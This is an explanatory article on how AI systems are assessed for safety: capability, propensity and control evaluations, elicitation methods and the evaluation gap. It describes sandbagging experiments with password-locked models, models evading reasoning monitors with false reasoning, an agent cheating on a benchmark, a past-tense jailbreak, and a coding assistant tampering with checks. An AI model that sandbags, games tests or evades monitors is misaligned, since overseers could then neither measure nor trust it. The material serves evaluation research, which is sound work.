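# Capability, propensity and control: how AI systems are assessed for safety and why evaluations can miss dangerous properties

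## The three questions of a safety assessment and the evaluation gap

A safety assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an attempt to find out whether the system could cause serious harm and whether the people who run it could prevent that harm. Companies and governments rely in part on these assessments when they decide whether to release a new system. Researchers ask three questions: what the system can do (capability), what it tends to do (propensity), and whether the safeguards around it would hold if it worked against them (control). They measure all three with tests, under conditions that differ from real use. The evaluation gap is the difference between what the tests show and how the system behaves, or what risk it poses, in real use.

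### Models, systems and evaluations

A chatbot is a system, and the model is only one part of it. The model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by an international team, defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. These other components can matter a great deal. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes among them the standing instructions that precede a user's message, the databases that the model can search, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps.

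The same model can run behind a chat window, where it produces only text, and inside a coding assistant that opens files and runs commands. Test results for one do not necessarily apply to the other. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that nobody can predict the size of the difference from a single format. It recommends testing a model in every setup in which people intend to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that developers may never have tested safeguards with the permissions and components that the working system has.

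Grey and Segerie describe an evaluation as having three elements: a property to assess, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way of drawing a conclusion from that evidence. Suppose the property is skill at breaking into computers. The method might be to give the system programs with known security flaws and count how many it exploits. The conclusion might be that the system could, or could not, help a criminal attack a hospital. That count records only how the system performed on those programs that day. Drawing the conclusion is a further step, which is easy to overlook because a score looks like a finding in itself.

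Grey and Segerie also distinguish evaluations from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark is a single measuring tool. Evaluators start from a threat model, a concrete account of how harm could come about, and choose tools to fit it. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, looks beyond whether a model can write malicious code and considers a chain of events in which the model uses security flaws to gain computing power, copies itself to other machines and evades detection. In practice people use the two terms loosely, and a thorough benchmark may qualify as an evaluation.

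### Capability, propensity and control

A software company might give its programmers an AI coding assistant that reads the company's code, writes new code and submits changes for approval. The assistant could write a working program that steals passwords if someone told it to, but it almost never adds anything harmful during its ordinary tasks. A separate program scans every change it submits, and a human programmer reviews the suspicious ones.

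Capability is what a system would succeed at if it tried, given suitable tools and prompting. The assistant has the capability to write malicious code even if it has never done so for a customer. A system's first attempt may not be its best, so evaluators try to draw the capability out with better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or further training. They call this elicitation. How hard they try depends on what they want to know. A test for a dangerous capability aims to find an upper bound, the most that anyone could get the system to do, whereas an ordinary capability test, as Grey and Segerie note, often measures performance under the conditions that users will actually meet. Evaluators cannot be sure that they have reached the upper bound. They can show that a capability exists but cannot prove that it is absent, because if the assistant fails to write working malware, it might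 still succeed with better elicitation.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when several courses of action are open to it. If a task is too hard, the assistant could say so, or it could alter the company's checks so that faulty code appears to pass. It is capable of both, and evaluators want to know how often it does each. Many researchers call tests of propensity "alignment evaluations", where alignment means a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values. A claim about propensity always applies to a particular range of situations. Evaluators may find that the assistant rarely writes malicious code unasked in the situations they checked, but this may not hold where a harmful shortcut offers an advantage that it didn't offer in ordinary tasks.

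Control is the ability of safeguards to prevent serious harm even if the system works against them. Bengio and colleagues use the word more widely, for the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. In a control evaluation, the evaluators assume, despite the assistant's good record, that it is trying to slip a flaw past the scanner and the human reviewer, and they measure how often it would succeed. Grey and Segerie stress that the adversary is the AI system, and that human attacks and misuse are a different problem. A good result can mean that the scanner works, or that the assistant lacks the skill to spread a subtle flaw over many changes that each look harmless. Grey and Segerie judged that models in 2025 lacked this skill, but safety that depends on its absence lasts only until a model acquires it.

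The properties overlap more than their definitions suggest. Truthfulness combines a capability (knowing the facts) with a propensity (reporting them honestly), so a model's truthfulness score can rise because the model knows more, even if it is no more honest. A model's propensities can also make its capabilities harder to measure. In a run on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, an agent that used OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the task, so the evaluators could not tell from that run whether it had the capability they meant to measure.

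### From two kinds of test to three

The scheme began with two parts. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has the propensity to apply its capabilities harmfully. The paper had 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. It addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in use.

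They also gave a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself is misaligned. Anyone deploying such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model would behave as intended.

This makes the assessment depend heavily on the propensity tests, which Shevlane and colleagues expected to be the hardest to build. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. A model that recognises a test could also behave well for as long as the test lasts, which is one reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for not relying on observed behaviour alone.

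The 2023 paper includes monitoring and isolation in a list of security practices for high-risk models. It names the model itself as a possible source of the threat and recommends that security teams attack the developer's infrastructure to find weaknesses. This is close to a control evaluation, but the paper does not treat it as a third kind of model evaluation with its own question and evidence.

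Two years later, Grey and Segerie's review, chapter 5 of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, added control to capability and propensity. It draws on work that Greenblatt and colleagues published in 2023 for the idea of testing safeguards against an uncooperative model. Adding control changes what a developer has to prove. If developers test only capability and propensity, the case for deploying a very capable model depends on showing that its tendencies are good. A control test lets the developer leave that question partly open and argue that the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model's tendencies were bad. This argument would form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

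Control tests only partly avoid the propensity question, because their results depend on how strong an attack the evaluators can elicit. Grey and Segerie advise evaluators to elicit the greatest capability and the worst propensity together, since a weak attack is a poor test of the defences. Underestimating the assistant's skill at hiding flaws therefore makes the assistant look less capable than it is and the safeguards look stronger than they are.

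Other schemes use different categories. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary framework that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are the tools and access a system has. For the coding assistant, these would include an internet connection or permission to submit changes without review. Affordances are part of a system's circumstances rather than its dispositions, and they affect how much damage a capability can do. In practice they overlap with control, because removing an affordance is one of the simplest safeguards. But a complete list of what the assistant can access would still leave open whether the remaining barriers would stop it from doing damage. Grey and Segerie treat affordances as part of test design and suggest that evaluators vary them from the bare minimum to everything that could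 be relevant.

### What the evaluation gap is

Bengio and colleagues define the evaluation gap as the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They apply the term to both capabilities and propensities, and attribute the gap to three limitations.

Many benchmarks do not measure the capability that their designers claim to measure. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, so the score overstates its ability. For some dangerous capabilities, an adequate test might require the model to carry out part of a dangerous activity, such as a step in weapons development. In experiments, researchers have also observed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

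Good benchmark performance also does not reliably predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment, but the experiment seems to support a narrower conclusion, because the researchers found the errors by testing for them, and a developer could have done the same before release. Their other example supports the claim better. When researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, they found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

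Better benchmarks can correct bad measurements, but they will still miss some failures because nobody can foresee every way a system might fail. For example, researchers got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this last problem with two sets. $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ contains the capabilities and behaviours that matter in the contexts under assessment, and $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$ contains those that evaluators have adequately characterised. If a behaviour is in the first set but not the second, a safeguard may depend on it even though no one has examined it. Control can therefore weaken even when the model's capabilities do not change, for instance when the software company connects its coding assistant to a new internal database and does not repeat the tests.

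Other researchers have used "evaluation gap" and similar terms to mean a shortage of good tests. In 2022, Hutchinson and colleagues described gaps in machine-learning practice between the range of concerns an evaluation should cover and the few that practitioners usually measured. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described an "evals gap" between the tests that rigorous safety claims would need and the tests available. Grey and Segerie use the term for the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can reliably measure. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean a mismatch between test and use, and a shortage of good tests is one cause of that mismatch.

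Test results can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. The more familiar error is false safety, in which the coding assistant passes its tests and later does harm that they did not reveal. But Bengio and colleagues observe that pre-deployment results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The same may be true of harmful work, in which case a high score on a hacking exercise may be a false alarm. Even afterwards, it is often hard to tell whether a test overstated or understated the danger. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It remains difficult to assess how far material obstacles still hold novices back, so the danger the companies were guarding against may have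 been real or exaggerated.

Other industries have also had to connect their tests to real-world events. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that evaluation historically improved safety where it tracked real-world risks, and that testing before release needs to be paired with monitoring after release. The paper cites a United States database of medical-device incidents, where reports of race-based failures informed new guidelines on who should be represented in device trials.

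For the coding assistant, the gap can open in any of the three parts, at the step from the test to the conclusion:

| Property | Question | Typical test | Conclusion the test should support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What could the assistant do if it tried? | Set it hacking tasks, with strong tools, careful prompting and repeated attempts | The most harm that it could do, or help someone else to do |
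| Propensity | What does it do when it has a choice? | Give it varied tasks that it can finish honestly or dishonestly, and count how often it does each | How often harmful behaviour is likely in use |
| Control | Would the safeguards stop it if it worked against them? | Have it try to slip flawed code past the scanner and the human reviewer | Serious harm is unlikely even if its tendencies are bad |

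## Capability: finding out what a system can do

Evaluators have to decide which harm worries them before they give the coding assistant a hacking task. Suppose they worry that a criminal with little training will use it to attack a hospital. The criminal would have to find a way into the hospital's network, move from the first machine to the important ones, and copy or lock the patient records. The evaluators can use this threat model to work out which skills to test and how much time and equipment to assume the attacker has.

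### From threat model to threshold

Evaluators then choose tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes three designs common among the Forum's member developers. In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, there is usually little reason to test further. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique for biological weapons. A threat simulation covers a long stretch of an attack. Novices might work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, so that evaluators can see how much the model raises their success rate.

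For the hospital, a bottleneck assessment might test only whether the assistant can get from one machine to the next, while a simulation would have it attack a replica of the whole network. The simulation takes more work, but it doesn't depend on the experts picking the right bottleneck.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's version, settings, tools and budget among the things that define a test. The budget is often a cap on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Scoring is simplest when a program can check the result, as in a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard type of hacking test in which the system has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a machine. Open-ended answers need a person or another model as judge. A badly chosen scoring rule can spoil any of these tests.

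Finally, the evaluators compare the result with a threshold. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. These thresholds are written in words, so someone has to judge which scores would cross them. Developers also consider whether a score is close enough to the threshold to warrant deeper tests. These judgments assume that the score is near the most the system can do.

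### What a failure leaves open

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

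A test can prove that a capability exists but not that it is absent, because proving absence would require evaluators to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Failing to elicit a capability after months of expert effort is much better evidence of its absence than failing on the first afternoon, but it still covers only the attempts people made.

A success can also mislead if it was a fluke. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This rule is sensible for comparing models, although an attacker may need to succeed only once.

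### Ways of drawing a capability out

The easiest form of elicitation is better prompting. Evaluators reword the task, add worked examples or ask the model to reason step by step, but the results are erratic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts on a group of models, some of which had hidden abilities. A few of the prompts were deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Many prompts, even irrelevant ones, raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of models with hidden abilities, and different models responded to different prompts. A prompt's effect on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another, and even an evaluator who has tried many prompts cannot predict what a new one would do.

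Repeated attempts add more, and it is easy to calculate how much. In best-of-N sampling, the evaluator collects N answers and keeps the best. Suppose the assistant breaks into a particular machine in 2% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

If the assistant has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular machine on each attempt, an evaluator who allowed five attempts would see no success about 90% of the time and might conclude that the assistant couldn't break in. A criminal who kept trying would probably succeed. But if the 2% is an average over 100 machines, and the assistant always gets into two of them and never into the rest, then repeated attempts on the same machine don't improve the chance of success.

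Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can see at once whether a stolen password works, but a wrong laboratory protocol may look just like a right one. To measure how much this matters, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Even the lower figure overstates what someone without an answer key would gain, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, whereas that person would have to pick out the right one.

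Tools and scaffolds let a model do things it could not do in a single reply, such as run a program, read the error message and try again. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-style tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. The simplest scaffold alternates between reasoning and action. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a software defect; counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain some of the difference.

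The results did not support Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. A 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites, found a larger gap: Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in a software engineering benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Good scaffolds also take work to build, so a low score may partly reflect how little time evaluators spent on them. METR, for example, spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and put less effort into the others.

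A larger computing budget lets the model go on working for longer. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit far above the usual level on five benchmarks and averaged the gains over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
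| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are rough averages, since the models differed from one another by almost as much as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small mainly because the usual limits there are already high.

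The hacking results matter more for a safety assessment. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this large budget was too small to show the most they could do. Newer models also generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluator who keeps the same modest budget from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

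Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, changes the model itself. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They gave it a web browser and rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats, and they used capture-the-flag challenges to train it in hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" either, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training tools.

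This is strong elicitation, since few attackers could match OpenAI's equipment. But if OpenAI had underestimated o3, a score below o3's would be less reassuring. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. That is a reason to include it when testing an open-weight model, because an attacker could teach the model too. But if outsiders can only send prompts to a model, its score after heavy fine-tuning may overstate what they could get it to do.

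Refusals are a simpler obstacle. A chatbot that declines to write an attack scores zero on that task, even if it could write one. To find out whether it has the skill, evaluators can test a version that its developer has trained not to refuse. This helps only if the model is openly refusing. When Taylor and colleagues trained models with hidden abilities this way, the models' scores did not rise, because they had been giving bad answers instead of refusing. The researchers also warn that careless training against refusals could produce a model that agrees to help and then quietly does the job badly.

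### The password-locked models

When a score stops rising, evaluators usually cannot tell whether they have reached the model's limit or run out of ideas. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by hiding the capability themselves. They trained models to perform well if a password appeared in the prompt and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For the programming task, for example, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learned to give the poor answers of a model with one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden capability without the password. Because they could measure the model's full performance with the password, they knew how much they had failed to recover.

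In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on problems from one subject also unlocked performance in other subjects, in some cases even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

The method was less reliable without good demonstrations. The researchers tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the programming skill but did poorly in mathematics, because the model it imitated was so weak that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. Demonstrations from a mediocre model, however many, also failed to restore full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's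 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

They cautioned that the good results might not generalise, because a password is a simple switch and a capability hidden for some other reason might depend on context in more complicated ways. Fine-tuning a finished model may also hide a skill only superficially. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training all unlocked eventually, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards. More recently, in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden knowledge in earlier test models of this kind was fairly easy to extract, and built a model that resists both prompting and fine-tuning on unrelated material.

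### Sandbagging

Evaluators can miss a capability because they lack skill or resources, but also because the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model might do this to avoid restrictions, or a dishonest developer might train it to, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from testers. A developer could also cause underperformance by accident, by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only teaching it to answer badly.

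There is good evidence that models can sandbag. Grey and Segerie cite research in which language models selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. Monitoring a model's written reasoning does not always expose sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which leading models evaded such monitoring 16 to 36% of the time by making up false reasoning. These results don't show how often a model would sandbag of its own accord, which is a question of propensity.

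Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, designed an auditing game to test whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models, and a second team, which did not know how they had been trained, had to pick out the sandbaggers. Two of the models were sandbaggers, both versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was the indentation in the description of its tools. It performed well with two spaces and badly with the usual four. The other three models were harmless, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

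In the first phase, the investigators had 160 hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. One suspect was a copy of the small Llama model, which the first team had padded to make the copy look bigger. The investigators expected more from a model of that apparent size, so they read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate.

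In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and they got two of the five right. Cedar's scores jumped after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The investigators ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but an analysis after the game showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. The same training also raised the scores of some harmless models, by 10 points in two cases that confused the investigators, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points, which suggests that the training had done more than unlock abilities Oak was hiding.

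These false alarms may not matter much for a decision about a threshold, because the developer needs to know how well the model can perform, not whether its earlier low score was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, even though it is an imperfect way to detect sandbagging. The demonstrations have to come from the task being tested, because training on other tasks did not reliably expose a model like Oak that sandbagged on only one. The researchers also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. They could not estimate error rates because they had only ten models over two games and one team of investigators.

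Inspecting a model's internals looks promising but is harder to rely on. In the first phase, the investigators used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes were right about Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, and the investigators did not trust them enough to act on the results. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), researchers got much better results with three small models in which they had installed the sandbagging themselves. They recorded the internal activity that a password produced, replayed it while the model worked on a task, and recovered the full capability in all three models.

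An outside evaluator would not have the password, although the exact password turned out to make little difference. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) deals with the same difficulty. Its method compares a model's activity when it sandbags with its activity when it is honest, but an evaluator who could switch on the honest behaviour would not need the method. As a substitute, the paper supplies the opening of the model's answer, which recovers part of the hidden capability. It is still unclear whether any of this would work on a large model that nobody had deliberately locked.

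### How large a safety margin should be

Developers can reasonably address under-elicitation by leaving a safety margin, which means adding safeguards while a model's score is still some way below the threshold. They then do not need to find the exact limit of the model's ability, because underestimating it does no harm if the shortfall is smaller than the margin.

Suppose a developer judges that solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks would cross the threshold, and decides to act at 40%. This 20-point margin would cover the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues got from larger budgets, but not the 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7, or the 29 points between light and heavy elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures come from other benchmarks, so they may not apply to hacking. Still, 20 points may not be enough, especially if the evaluators used both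 a poor scaffold and a small budget. A very large margin, however, would lead the developer to put burdensome restrictions on many models that are nowhere near dangerous.

Measurements on the same model and tasks would best justify a particular margin. If a better scaffold, ten times the budget and some fine-tuning barely change the score, a small margin is defensible. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, as it was in AISI's capture-the-flag tests, the evaluators have a lower bound and little idea how far above it the model's limit is. They could also test their own skill, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, by having coworkers hide a capability of known size and measuring how much of it they can recover. If they regularly miss a quarter of the hidden performance, they have a rough estimate of their shortfall, though only for capabilities hidden in similar ways.

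The margin also has to last until the next assessment. People will keep building better scaffolds for a model after its release, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep improving it indefinitely. The developer therefore has to add an allowance for future progress to the shortfall measured today. Results from older models may be a poor basis for this allowance because newer models often benefit more from large budgets.

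Sandbagging is a more serious problem for the argument. A margin is meant to cover shortfalls unrelated to the threshold, but a model that underperforms on purpose could aim for a score below the margin. Cedar performed like a model with about a ninth of its parameters, a gap too large for any ordinary margin to cover. A developer who relies on a margin therefore needs separate evidence that the model was not holding back. At present the best evidence comes from fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations, but these may not exist for a task that no human expert can do.

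## Propensity: finding out what a system tends to do

Evaluators can establish that a system has a capability from one success, but to measure a propensity they need to know how often the behavior occurs. Suppose the coding assistant once altered the company's checks so that faulty code appeared to pass. The evaluators would know that this can happen, but not whether it happens in one task in ten or one in ten thousand. The company might accept the assistant at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

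### A rate instead of a maximum

Evaluators look for the maximum of a capability, but a propensity is a rate that depends on the situations in the test. Suppose the assistant alters the checks in 1% of the tasks that it can finish and in 30% of those that are too hard for it. A test with equal numbers of both gives a rate of 15.5%. If only one task in twenty is too hard in the company's real work, the rate there is about 2.5%. Each figure is correct only for its own mix of tasks.

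Elicitation also works differently for propensity than for capability. A better prompt can reveal a capability the assistant already has. But if a prompt tells the assistant to pass the checks at any cost and the assistant then alters the checks, the evaluators may have caused the behaviour they wanted to measure. They can avoid this by testing under ordinary conditions, with the instructions the company actually uses. When a single bad act could do great damage, they may instead search for the conditions most likely to produce it, but then they learn whether the assistant would ever do it, not how often.

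Scoring also takes more judgment than in a capture-the-flag exercise. If code that was faulty now passes the company's checks, the assistant may have fixed the code or deleted a check, so evaluators have to look at the steps it took.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

A truthfulness score can rise a long way without any gain in honesty. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a test and reports what it believes 90% of the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses, it answers 54% of the questions truthfully. A later model that is equally honest but knows 80% of the answers scores 72%. Its developer could present the 18-point gain as progress in honesty, although it comes entirely from the later model's greater knowledge.

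Evaluators can distinguish lying from honest error by first asking the model each question neutrally, several times, to establish what it believes. They then ask again in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as when the model is playing a salesman, and count how often it contradicts its earlier answers. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake passes, as it should. The method assumes that the neutral answers were sincere.

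Other tests also mix capability with propensity. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. It produces poor assignments even though it could find the best ones, so a test that recorded only its results would make it look unskilled.

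### A formal model of propensity

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted to measure propensities as rigorously as psychologists measure abilities. They started from item response theory, a method for estimating a person's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common version gives the probability of success as

$$P(y_i=1 \mid \theta, b_i, a_i)=\sigma\big(a_i(\theta-b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

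Here $y_i$ is 1 if the test-taker succeeds on question $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how sharply the probability of success rises as ability passes difficulty. It is positive, so more ability always raises that probability. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If $a_i=1$, an ability two units above the difficulty gives an 88% chance.

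With a propensity, more can hurt. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless model picks the long shot and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both fail. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replaced the single difficulty with a band that runs from a lower limit $b_{l,i}$ to an upper limit $b_{u,i}$, and multiplied two logistic curves:

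$$P(y_i=1 \mid \theta, b_{l,i}, b_{u,i}, a_i)=A_i\,\sigma\big(a'_i(\theta-b_{l,i})\big)\,\sigma\big(a'_i(b_{u,i}-\theta)\big).$$

Now $\theta$ is the model's position on a propensity scale, such as the one from reckless to timid. The first curve lowers the probability when $\theta$ is below the band, and the second lowers it when $\theta$ is above. The other two symbols are corrections that depend on half the width of the band, $r_i=(b_{u,i}-b_{l,i})/2$:

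$$a'_i=a_i+e^{1/r_i}-1, \qquad A_i=\big[\sigma(a'_i r_i)\big]^{-2}.$$

The factor $A_i$ makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. The adjusted slope $a'_i$ is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near 50% at the limits. For a band from −2 to 4 with $a_i=1$, the probability is 1 at $\theta=1$ and about 52% at either limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary ability model.

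The researchers tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They made about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 set each question's band using a written scale from −3 to 3. The researchers then looked for the value of $\theta$ that made a model's answers most likely.

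They checked the method on twelve models by instructing each to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths. In most cases the estimates followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included a Nemotron model that hardly responded to instructions about introversion (0.12). The models also differed without instructions. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

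Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then asked whether propensities help predict performance. They took 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, and rated each for the 18 capabilities and four propensities it called for. A classifier used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. For most models, adding the propensity ratings raised the score by only 0.02 or 0.03. On six existing benchmarks, the average gain was 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, and 0.0015 otherwise.

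These gains are small and concern correct answers, not harmful acts. For many dangerous behaviours, the band would have only an upper limit, because less is always better. A band with two limits suits tendencies such as caution. A coding assistant that never asks for permission may delete the wrong files, and one that asks before every step is of little use. But the model gives each system a single position on the scale, and a system may be cautious in one situation and reckless in another.

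### PropensityBench

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's behaviour changes when the situation gets harder. They tested agents, which are models that act through tools, in simulated workplaces. Each agent had a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions forbade the dangerous tool and explained the harm it would cause. In one case, the agent needed access to computer logs and could get it by giving itself unauthorised privileges. The dangerous tool took no special skill to use, so the agent's choice would reflect propensity, not capability.

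Every correct attempt to use the safe tool produced an error and a notice that the underlying software was at fault, not the agent. The agent could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

The researchers wrote 979 scenarios with the help of language models, covering cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, which means an AI system copying itself or gaining resources and influence. A team of 54 reviewers checked them, and the researchers removed those that the reviewers found incoherent. They ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tests:

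- **Time:** a deadline gets closer.
- **Money:** the organisation loses revenue and approaches bankruptcy.
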